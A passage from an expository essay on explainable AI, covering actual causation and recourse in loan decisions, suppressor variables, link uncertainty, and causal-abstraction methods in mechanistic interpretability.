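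*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three definitions of actual causation developed from Halpern's earlier work with Judea Pearl. All three require that the cause and the outcome both occurred, and that changing the cause would have prevented the outcome under some permitted circumstances. They also require that no part of the cause meets these conditions by itself. Without this last requirement, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The same requirement would remove Sara's surname from the causes of her refusal.

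The definitions differ in the values they let us give other variables when we test whether a fact is a cause. The 2001 and 2005 versions allow values the variables did not actually have, within certain limits. We can therefore suppose that Omar earns 30. His default then determines the decision, so it is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is his low income. The 2015 version lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. With Omar's income held at 25, removing the default does not change the decision. Only changing both facts would have reversed it, so the cause is the combination, and each fact is part of that cause.

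Halpern sees merit in both results. The older versions are closer to ordinary speech, since most people would call each fact a cause. The newer version distinguishes this bank from one that refuses only people with both a default and a low income, where each fact would pass the but-for test. The newer version also avoids some odd results. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it after all. On the older versions, the antidote is a cause of the person's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. On the newer one, it is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint.

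The answer can also depend on the order in which the program runs its checks. Suppose the bank's program checks for defaults first and stops if it finds one, so it never checks Omar's income. Halpern discusses a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. If our causal model includes variables for whose rock hits the bottle, then Suzy's throw is a cause on all three definitions and Billy's is not. Likewise, we can include a variable for whether the income check triggered Omar's refusal, which it didn't. If we hold that variable fixed and remove the default, nothing triggers a refusal, so the default is a cause and the low income is not.

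A program that always makes both checks would reach the same decision as the bank's program for every applicant, so no search for counterfactuals can settle what caused the bank to refuse Omar. This may not matter to Omar, who needs to know about both problems. If the bank told him only about the default, he might spend months getting an error in his record corrected and then find that his income was too low anyway.

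In other cases it matters a great deal. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, describes a hiring process where candidates get the job only if neither Billy nor Cindy rejects them. Billy rejects everyone who is religious and Cindy rejects everyone who isn't. A candidate's religion never changes the result, because nobody gets the job, so a counterfactual explanation would not mention it. Baron's complete list would omit religion too, since the list covers only the inputs and the final output. Yet a religious candidate fails because Billy objects to religion. We can show this if our causal model includes the two rejections. If we hold fixed the fact that Cindy did not reject this candidate and change the candidate's religion, the candidate gets the job. Beckers, using a different definition of actual causation, also counts religion as a cause here and concludes that the process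 is unfair.

### What the person already knows

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, distinguish explanations from causes. Whether something is an explanation depends on what the person asking already knows, which they represent as the set of situations that the person considers possible. Relative to that set, a fact explains an outcome if

1. the outcome occurs in every situation in the set;
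2. in every one of those situations where the fact holds, it includes an actual cause of the outcome;
3. no part of the fact meets the second condition by itself;
4. the fact holds in some of the situations and not in others, so the person doesn't already know it.

Suppose Omar's brother knows the bank's rule and that the bank refused Omar, but knows nothing about Omar's finances. For all he knows, Omar has a default, a low income, or both. Halpern and Pearl use the older kind of definition of a cause, so either fact alone would explain the refusal to the brother. Omar already knows both facts, so if he also knows the rule, there is nothing left to explain to him.

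If Omar doesn't know the rule, he needs to be told the rule. Halpern and Pearl allow an explanation to include pieces of the causal model for this reason. They borrow an example about a man with lung cancer who worked for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who already knows about his job needs to hear how asbestos is connected to cancer, while someone who already knows about that connection needs to hear about his job.

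Like most people who apply for loans, Sara is in Omar's position. She knows what she earns and where she lives, but not what the bank does with this information. She learns one result of the formula from the statement "With an income of 45, you would have got the loan." This supports Buijsman's complaint that a lone counterfactual lacks the generalization that an explanation needs.

### From explanation to advice

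Sara can't honestly write a higher income on the form until she earns it, and earning more may change other things about her. Computer scientists use the term algorithmic recourse for the problem of finding something a person can do to reverse a decision. Suppose each extra 1 of income adds 0.5 to Sara's savings. If she raises her income to 44, her savings rise to 12 and her score is 88 + 12 = 100, so she needs only 4 more in income rather than 5.

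Raising her income can also reduce her savings. If she has to pay three thousand for a course to get a better job, her savings fall to 7. She then needs an income of 46.5 to reach the required score (93 + 7 = 100). If she relied on the figure of 45, she would score only 97.

Beckers works through a similar case, adapted from Karimi and colleagues. A bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings is more than 225,000. An applicant has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, so the total is 200,000. The savings consist of an initial deposit of 2,500 plus three-tenths of income. If we hold savings at 25,000, the applicant needs an income of just over 100,000. If savings rise with income, just over 85,000 is enough, because savings then reach 28,000 and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

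The advice to earn 85,000 is risky if the bank gives only the income figure, because the applicant might earn that much, spend the extra savings, and be refused again. Likewise, if Sara earned 44 and spent the extra 2, she would score 98. Beckers therefore argues that an explanation should also state which variables a person must not interfere with. Sara's explanation would be "Earn 44, and let your savings grow as they normally would." This differs from holding her savings fixed at 10, which would require her to get rid of the extra 2.

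The same problem arises when an explanation identifies conditions that guarantee an outcome. At Beckers's bank, only people with savings of more than a million take out a safety deposit box, so everyone with a box gets a loan, but taking out a box won't help anyone get approved. Savings of 45,001 do guarantee a loan, whatever the applicant's income. An income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 also lead to approval, because they produce savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, but only if the applicant leaves the savings alone. Spending 20,000 of them would reduce the total to 150,000, which is too low for approval.

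Beckers defines actual causation in terms of such guarantees. Roughly, a fact is an actual cause if it belongs to a minimal set of conditions that guarantee the outcome, and some alternative to it would not have guaranteed the outcome as well. Omar's default is a cause because it guarantees a refusal, whereas a clean record does not. His low income is a cause for the same reason, so he knows he has to deal with both.

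The comparison with an alternative prevents some bad advice, such as starting a fire to protect a building. Suppose a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers, which put it out before the building burns down. If the sprinklers work, the fire guarantees that the building survives. But the absence of a fire guarantees this even if the sprinklers are broken, so the fire is not a cause of the building's survival.

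Beckers proves that if no input affects another, it makes no difference whether we hold the other inputs fixed or let them respond. The entries on a form satisfy this condition, since correcting a wrong entry for income doesn't alter the entry for savings. This supports part of Wachter and colleagues' defence of doing without a causal model, because one use they had in mind was checking a person's data for mistakes. If the bank had recorded Sara's income incorrectly, 45 would be the right figure for her to compare with her payslips.

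It is hard to advise a person on what to do next without a causal model of their life, and such a model is hard to get. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model, but nobody has that for Sara's finances. If each extra unit of income raised her savings by only 0.3 instead of 0.5, an income of 44 would give her a score of 88 + 11.2 = 99.2, and the bank would refuse her again. Unless the bank has good evidence about how its applicants save, it should tell her to aim for an income of 45 and keep her savings at 10 or more.

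## When does explaining a model tell us about the world?

Suppose a clinic wants to predict z, the severity of a disease, from two measurements. The first is x₁ = z + d, where d is a disturbance that is independent of the disease. The second is x₂ = d. The best model subtracts one from the other:

output = x₁ − x₂ = (z + d) − d = z

This model is never wrong. Its weights of 1 and −1 are equal in size, although x₂ alone carries no information about the disease. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because it improves predictions only by removing noise from another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives this example. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a more realistic one, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a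 model may need to give age a weight to correct the blood pressure readings.

A patient with z = 3 and d = 4 has measurements of 7 and 4, and the output is 3. If someone types 6 into the second field, the output falls to 7 − 6 = 1, so x₂ is a cause of the output by Woodward's definition. But if the patient's disturbance had really been 6, the first measurement would have been 9 and the output would still have been 3. An explanation that gives x₂ a large score is therefore correct about the program, but it would mislead a researcher who took it as a clue to the disease.

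Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and the usual Shapley values can all violate this condition. Tests of faithfulness don't reveal the problem, because removing x₂ makes the model's predictions worse. Insisting on an interpretable model doesn't help either, because x₁ − x₂ is about as simple as a model can be.

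The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. Suppose an aptitude test underrates one group of applicants by 5 points, although the groups are equally able. A hiring model that adds the 5 points back gives group membership a non-zero weight, and an auditor who saw only the weight might mistake the correction for a bias. Doctors can make a similar mistake. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that they may wrongly conclude that a model is untrustworthy if they see a high score for a feature they know is unrelated to a disease. The paper also says it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

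### Using a model to learn about the data

We can still use the clinic's model to learn something about patients if we observe x₂ instead of intervening on it. When we set x₂ for every patient and leave x₁ unchanged, the average output falls by 1 for every unit we add to x₂. But when we group patients by the x₂ they already have, the average output is the same in every group, which correctly shows that x₂ and the disease are unrelated.

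*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes model audit, which examines the model itself, from scientific inference, which uses the model to learn about the world. It shows how to design analyses for scientific inference that estimate properties of the data's probability distribution and the uncertainty of those estimates. Without further assumptions, these analyses reveal only associations.

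They also explain why scientists can't usually read such findings off a model's parameters. In their example, a researcher uses a straight line to predict pupils' maths grades from their Portuguese grades. The slope is 0.77, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91, and it represents the strength of the association between the grades. A neural network that uses all the available features reduces the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights can be interpreted in this way. The clinic's model shows that linear models can have this problem too. The slope for Portuguese grades is easy to interpret partly because the model has no other features.

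### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that we can use a network to understand something else without first understanding the network itself, even if its weights mean nothing to us. According to Sullivan, the main limit on our understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity or opacity.

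Sullivan's first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin are placed on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this repeats until no coin needs to move, by which point the board is segregated. This is a how-possibly explanation, since it shows that mild preferences about neighbours could be enough to segregate a city. It could not explain why any real city was segregated until researchers found evidence, years later, that such preferences influence where people move. Learning more about the program or the movements of individual coins would not have helped explain real segregation.

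Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first identifies melanoma from photographs of moles. Doctors already knew that a mole's appearance is evidence of cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The second, Deep Patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records, but it was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of tests did not help distinguish patients. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.

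The third network used photographs from dating websites to distinguish gay from straight people. With five photographs of each person, its accuracy was 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the link uncertainty is very large, because the network also picked up on grooming and on conventions for dating photographs, which are no evidence for that theory.

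The philosophers Räz and Beisbart agree that the link matters, but they point out that these cases do not show that opacity is harmless. The comparison keeps opacity constant, so it can't show what difference opacity makes.

They also reject Sullivan's analogy with a climate scientist who uses a program to calculate factorials without knowing which of two standard procedures it follows. The scientist knows what a factorial is, but nobody has a comparable description of the function that an image classifier computes. Even black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels allow about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, and a standard collection of handwritten digits in this format has labels for only 70,000.

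Räz and Beisbart's main objection is that a network can make good predictions for the wrong reasons. To rule this out, we need to know which features the network uses and how it combines them, which is knowledge about the network. Reducing link uncertainty and understanding the model are therefore not separate tasks. Räz and Beisbart accept that opaque networks can suggest hypotheses and reveal correlations, but they deny that this is enough to understand why something happens.

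Sullivan's *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* discusses a highly accurate network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a low risk of death. Their risk was low because of the treatment hospitals already gave them. A doctor who used the rating to decide on treatment might withhold the care that kept these patients alive. To avoid this mistake, the doctor has to know that asthma lowers the network's risk rating, which is a fact about the model, and also why these patients survive, which depends on how hospitals treat them.

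Sullivan now says that how much we need to know about a model depends on what we want to understand, and that feature importance can be relevant to reducing link uncertainty. This comes close to Räz and Beisbart's position, and both sides also agree that causal hypotheses drawn from a network need further research. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that the missing knowledge concerns the mechanism, since models fitted to data already have an empirical link to the world. This fits the pneumonia case well, where the association between asthma and survival was real and treatment was the mechanism behind it.

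### Accurate models with faithful explanations

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that making models more accurate and explanations more faithful can never be enough to close the gap between explaining a model and explaining the world. Accuracy tests compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model. Neither test compares how the model works with how the world works.

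Their first example is a set of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on laterality markers, which label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps were faithful to the networks, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as signs of disease in the lungs. Telling the two apart required knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from.

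Testing at new hospitals exposed that problem, but it would not expose a misleading feature that accompanies the disease everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones when staff take the X-ray. A model that detects posture and a model that detects disease will make the same predictions for every available patient. An X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would distinguish the two models, but by assumption none is available. Researchers would have to edit an image, or find a ward where staff position everyone the same way. Both require knowledge about the disease or the ward that researchers cannot get from the model.

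The gap remains even if the model's predictions are perfect. Suppose a process in nature adds two quantities and then doubles the result, 2(a + b), while a model doubles each quantity and then adds them, 2a + 2b. Both give the same output for every input. A faithful description of the model's steps includes the intermediate quantity 2a, which does not occur in the natural process. We could force the model to add first, but then we would be relying on what we already knew about the process.

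Oh and Jin are right that accuracy and faithfulness don't guarantee that a model shares the world's structure. But they also argue that the two together can't justify any belief about that structure, because a false belief could have the same support. This standard is too strict, since most scientific evidence is compatible with some false theory. Accurate predictions under very different conditions can make it more likely that the model and the world work alike. How much more likely depends on how many other mechanisms would have predicted equally well, and judging that takes knowledge of the subject.

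### Are all the questions causal?

Karimi believes that explainable AI needs to look for the causal model behind the system. The argument starts from six questions:

| Subject | Questions | What a correct answer must match |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate the data? | The observed probabilities and the factors behind them |
| Model | How does the model transform inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms function? | The effects of interventions |
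| Decision | Why does the model make this decision? Why would it differ if the input had been different? | What would have happened in this case |

Karimi's sufficiency theorem states that, if there are no causal loops or unmeasured common causes, anyone who has the true causal model can answer all six questions correctly. The proof is short because a causal model determines all the probabilities, effects and counterfactuals in the last column, and Karimi defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the true model.

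The necessity theorem states that a causal model with even one wrong equation, or with wrong probabilities for the variables it leaves unexplained, will give a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. The theorem assumes that for any two different causal models, at least one of the questions has a different answer in each. It follows almost immediately from this assumption, so we should ask whether the assumption is true.

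The assumption is plausible when two models disagree about whether X causes Y or Y causes X, because an intervention on X would change Y only if X is the cause. It fails for some models that differ only in notation. Suppose savings = years + u, where u is unobserved and equally likely to be 1 or −1. Writing savings = years − u instead changes the equation, but not any probability, effect of an intervention or counterfactual involving years and savings. We would have to exclude such pairs or count them as one model.

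Even if we grant the assumption, the theorem applies only to someone who needs complete answers to all six questions. Sara can learn from the bank's formula why it refused her, without knowing how applicants come to have savings. Some questions about AI are also not causal. For example, the earlier proof that no weighted sum can approve only the people with exactly one of two advantages explains a model's errors by mathematics alone.

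It is also unclear which causal model is "the true" one. The theorems refer to the process that generates the data, which Karimi distinguishes from the AI model. But Karimi also says that questions about an AI's architecture concern the AI's own causal model. In the clinic, the causal model of the world is x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, and the program's is output = x₁ − x₂. The second measurement is therefore a cause of the output but not of the disease. Knowing where the data come from does not tell us how the program works, or vice versa.

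The sufficiency theorem therefore needs a causal model that covers both the world and the AI. Karimi's proof includes the AI's inputs, internal parts and outputs. But the owner of a neural network already has a complete causal model of the AI, its code and weights, and the network is still opaque. Karimi recognises this and calls for simpler causal models in terms that people can follow. So the true causal model is enough to calculate correct answers but not to understand them.

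Karimi anticipates the objection that this replaces one hard problem with another. Hidden common causes can mislead attempts to infer a causal model from data, several models may fit equally well, and the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Karimi replies that the true causal model is an ideal, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which is rarely available but gives researchers something to measure progress against. In practice, partial causal knowledge can help, and correlations may be enough for detecting patterns or anomalies. This advice is reasonable but much weaker than the claim that the true model is necessary.

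Another objection is that causal models may not match how people think. We reason about objects and forces, and ask what would have happened if an object had not been there, or if a reasonable person had acted differently. Such questions are hard to express with a fixed list of variables. Karimi suggests adding more abstract levels to causal models, but accepts that this is an open problem and that critics think it may take different tools altogether.

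### Certainty before understanding

Afroogh and colleagues, including Karimi and Haufe, propose that experts check an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of trying to explain the predictions afterwards. This could make science more reliable without making it easier to understand.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists who use AI may believe they understand more about the world than they do. A researcher at the clinic could easily make this mistake, because the model's predictions are perfect and the explanation of its weights is correct. Huxley's *AI traps and illusions* describes two of the illusions Messeri and Crockett identify. In the illusion of depth, people mistake an AI's knowledge for their own. In the illusion of breadth, they concentrate on questions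 that AI can test and overlook the rest. Messeri and Crockett fear that a few methods and viewpoints will come to dominate science, making it less innovative and more prone to error.

In mathematics, people can be certain of an AI's result and still not understand it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of a collection of AI-generated mathematical papers and supporting proof files on 6 October 2026. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the collection included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

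Such a proof leaves no link uncertainty as long as the statement in Lean matches the conjecture mathematicians had in mind, because the computer has then checked the claim they care about. But it has checked only that each step follows from earlier ones, and a valid deduction need not explain its conclusion, as with the flagpole and its shadow. Even if a proof contains an explanation, someone still has to find and understand it.

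Winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, have cautioned that benchmarking AI on mathematical problems can put producing solutions ahead of human understanding. Zhu and colleagues distinguish between whether the evidence supports an explanation and whether people understand it. Further investigation can help settle whether the evidence supports it, while teaching, exploration or practice can help people understand it. The clinic's researcher needs more evidence about the disease, whereas a mathematician with a checked proof needs to learn how it works.

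Universities and conferences have long treated a correct proof as a sign that its author understands the problem. In August 2026, Feige noted in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that there were more and more works done almost entirely by AI that were comparable in quality to papers at major conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, then introduced experimental rules for 2027 that allow authors to use AI but require them to submit a video in which one of them explains the work. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

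## When does a description of a network's internal parts explain what it does?

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that a neural network's weights already give us a complete causal account of it, but at a level of detail that people cannot use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for larger parts with recognisable tasks and try to describe how they work together.

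### Mechanisms in biology and in networks

According to the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden, Carl Craver and William Bechtel, scientists often explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism behind it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon. For example, describing the heart's mechanism means describing how its chambers, valves and muscle move blood, not just saying that the heart exists to pump it.

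A mechanistic explanation requires more than Woodward's minimal explanation. We can use a rule that relates Sara's income to the bank's decision to work out what would have changed the decision, even if the rule describes no part of the program. A mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts and describe what each one does and how they are arranged. The parts may also have mechanisms of their own. A brain cell fires because ion channels open and close, and a biologist can describe the firing or the channels without deciding which is the real mechanism.

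Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that we should study complex networks the way biologists study organisms. Most explanation methods answer one narrow question at a time, and the answers don't add up to an account of how the network works. In their example, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classifies an apple labelled "phone" as a phone. Highlighting the label shows that it mattered but not why. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some that respond to both images and text, which explains the mistake and lets us predict others like it.

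Kästner and Crook describe three activities that such research borrows from biology. Decomposition divides what a system does into smaller tasks, localisation assigns each task to a part, and recomposition builds the system up again from its parts. Their example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. For each neuron in the early layers, Olah's team generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They grouped the neurons by what they seemed to detect, then traced the weights back from the neurons that responded to curves. They found that simple edge filters combine into short line segments, which combine into lines and rough curves, which in turn combine into curves. This mechanism involves about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe it.

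To rule out the possibility that the neurons detected only particular curved objects, the team showed the network artificial curves and found that changing their colour and fill made no difference. They also set the weights of a new network by hand, following their description, and its responses closely resembled the original's. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that the description would probably have failed if it were false. By itself, the rebuilt circuit shows only that this organisation is enough to detect curves, since a different organisation might have produced similar responses. The evidence that the original network works this way is stronger because the team had first found the organisation in the original weights.

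### Four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the explanations it seeks. These must be

- model-level: they explain the network itself, not the larger software system that uses it;
- ontic: the things they mention are real, not just convenient fictions;
- causal-mechanistic: they follow the process step by step from cause to effect, without gaps;
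- falsifiable.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define the last condition separately. It usually means that some possible observation would show the explanation to be false.

We can apply these conditions to circuits that Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues traced in 2025 in a language model writing rhyming couplets. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how the team built a replacement model, in which simpler components stand in for parts of the original. The team trained each component to give the same outputs as the part it replaces, but with far fewer active units. These units, called features, are easier to interpret than the original neurons. The team then mapped how the features affect one another, ending with output features that directly raise or lower the probability of particular words.

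For any single word, the circuit meets the model-level condition because it explains the probabilities that the network assigns. The finished couplet also depends on the surrounding system, which picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The circuit is falsifiable too, because if a feature is supposed to promote a rhyming word, suppressing the corresponding activity in the original network should make that word less likely.

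The ontic condition is harder to meet, because the features belong to the replacement model. A component can copy another's inputs and outputs without working in the same way, just as 2a + 2b and 2(a + b) always give the same result through different steps. Wherever the replacement fails to reproduce the original, the causal chain has a gap. We should therefore treat the couplet circuit as a hypothesis about the original network until interventions on that network confirm it. The curve detector account has an advantage here, because it describes the network's own neurons and weights.

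Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction in terms of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it describes also match the model's, layer by layer.

### Swapping internal states

Suppose a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and returns their sum. We hypothesize that it first computes a + b, holds the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds c. To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the state of those neurons. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), but force the neurons into the recorded state. If the hypothesis is right, they now hold 4 + 5 = 9, so the network adds 3 and returns 12 instead of 6.

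Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. The input we run, here (1, 2, 3), is the base, and the input that supplies the internal state is the source. An output of 12 would be encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The table gives the output we should expect with the base (1, 2, 3), depending on what the neurons really hold:

| What the neurons hold | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (3, 6, 10) |
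|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a alone | 9 | 8 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Replacing any two numbers in (1, 2, 3) with their counterparts in (4, 5, 6) adds 6 to the total, because each counterpart is 3 larger. The source (3, 6, 10) distinguishes the hypotheses because the increase depends on which pair is replaced. Testing the network on more sums would not distinguish them, because it gets every sum right whichever pair it adds first.

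Researchers therefore make many swaps and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps in which the network gives the output the hypothesis predicts. If the base and source were always the same input, this would be ordinary accuracy.

A wrong hypothesis can still score above zero. Suppose the neurons hold b + c, and we test the hypothesis that they hold a + b. The prediction is right only when a and c change by the same amount from base to source. This happens in 6.7 per cent of swaps when the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, and in 37.5 per cent when they are random 0s and 1s. So to judge a score, we need to know what wrong hypotheses would score.

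The general theory compares two causal models, a simple algorithm and a detailed network. An alignment connects them by assigning each variable in the algorithm its own group of network variables, and translating the states of each group into values of that variable. It ignores any network variables that are left over. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, under this alignment, if

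τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions. It should make no difference whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how nearly a network meets this standard, judged by its outputs.

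A network may also spread one quantity over several neurons. Suppose two neurons hold

n₁ = (a + b) + 3c

n₂ = (a + b) − c

and the network returns (n₁ + n₂)/2, which equals a + b + c. Neither neuron holds a + b, but the combination (n₁ + 3n₂)/4 does. The neurons hold 12 and 0 for the input (1, 2, 3), and 27 and 3 for (4, 5, 6). If we copy only the first neuron's value from source to base, the output is 13.5, which matches nothing in the table. If we change the combination from 3 to 9 and leave c alone, the neurons hold 18 and 6, and the output is 12.

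Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the theory on a slightly harder task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With three shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, few enough to test all 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and all 81³ = 531,441 combinations with two. A network with weights set by hand to follow the algorithm passed every test. Inspecting the weights of a network trained on the same task did not reveal how it worked. But distributed alignment search, a method that searches through combinations of neurons, found an alignment that made the algorithm an abstraction of the trained network too.

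### More than one mechanism can fit

Suppose three neurons in a network, n₁, n₂ and n₃, hold the numbers a, b and c, and the network adds all three in one step to produce its output. We can still replace the value of n₁ + n₂ with its value from another input, while leaving n₁ − n₂ and n₃ unchanged. The output will always be what we would expect if the network had first computed a + b. The same procedure with n₂ + n₃ supports the hypothesis that the network first computes b + c, and with n₁ + n₃ it supports a + c. All three hypotheses have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, although the network never computes any of these intermediate sums.

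After a network replaces a and b with their sum, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) must leave it in the same state. They do in the network with two neurons but not in the network with three. Different states don't prove that a network never calculates the sum, because it might calculate a + b and also keep a copy of each number.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found ambiguity at every stage of the search for mechanisms. Several different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The results of interventions could support more than one algorithm for the same network, and could support locating the same algorithm in different parts of it. In statistical terms, the mechanism was not identifiable, meaning that the evidence did not single out one answer.

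This has two common causes. Sometimes we know too little about the network, as when we know only that it adds correctly. At other times the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, just as Omar's past default and low income were each enough for a refusal. Disabling part of such a network may not change its behaviour, because other parts compensate. Researchers call this the hydra effect. The unchanged behaviour therefore doesn't show that the disabled part was doing nothing.

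The choice of alignment can make the problem much worse. In the examples so far, we translated the network's states with simple weighted sums. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the translation can be as complicated as we like, any network fits any algorithm perfectly, under fairly weak assumptions. One is that different inputs leave the network in different internal states. Another, roughly, is that each possible output has an internal state that produces it. A sufficiently complicated translation can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the internal state, computes what the algorithm would do with it, and picks an internal state that leads to the required output. We learn nothing about the network from such a fit, because the translation itself carries out the algorithm.

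This also happens in practice. The paper reports interchange intervention accuracies of over 80 per cent for networks with random weights when the translations are non-linear. Restricting translations to linear ones avoids the theorem, but a researcher who does this could miss any information the network stores in a non-linear form. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which translations to allow. Linear translations also do not guarantee a correct result, since they were enough to support three wrong hypotheses about the three-neuron network.

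### Comparison with untrained networks

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain activity that appeared related to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If one tests 1,000 unrelated measurements and accepts any result that would occur by chance one time in twenty, about 50 will pass.

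Méloux and colleagues reproduce the mistake in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They replaced all the weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones, then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its internal activity correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a small classifier they trained on that activity, also predicted this with some success.

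Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, but interpreting the probe's success requires comparing how well it does on the trained network and on a random one of the same design. A random network scrambles its input without necessarily destroying the information in it, so a probe may still pick out reviews that contain words like "wonderful". Being able to read sentiment from a network's activity therefore doesn't prove that the network has computed the sentiment.

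Méloux and colleagues propose treating every explanation as a surrogate model that answers causal questions about a network. One such question is what the network would return if we set a certain neuron to 9. To judge an explanation, we have to choose a set of questions and how often each is asked (μ), the kinds of explanation we will consider, and a measure D of how far an answer is from the truth. The error of an explanation e is then

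L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

If the questions are interchange interventions and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, then L is 1 minus the interchange intervention accuracy. The wrong hypothesis about random digits has an error of 0.933. In the three-neuron network, all three hypotheses have an error of 0.

The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences we have agreed to ignore, such as the choice of coordinates. When several explanations tie, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report them all. More data of the same kind won't break the tie, but researchers can ask further questions, especially about more targeted interventions, or consider fewer kinds of explanation. Preferring simple explanations narrows the choice, but many incompatible circuits can remain even among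 the smallest that reproduce a network's behaviour.

They also recommend reporting how much a result changes with different data and settings, and repeating the analysis on networks known to lack the mechanism. Repeating it needn't take much computation. If a trained network scores higher than each of 20 randomised versions, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. Applied to causal abstraction, the comparison would show whether random networks also reach an accuracy of, say, 80 per cent, in which case that accuracy means little. It would not help us choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network perfectly and fail on random ones.

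This approach lets researchers choose questions that suit their purposes, but the network then determines which explanation answers them best. Méloux and colleagues don't intend it for exploratory work or for studies of what people understand.

### Is there one true decomposition?

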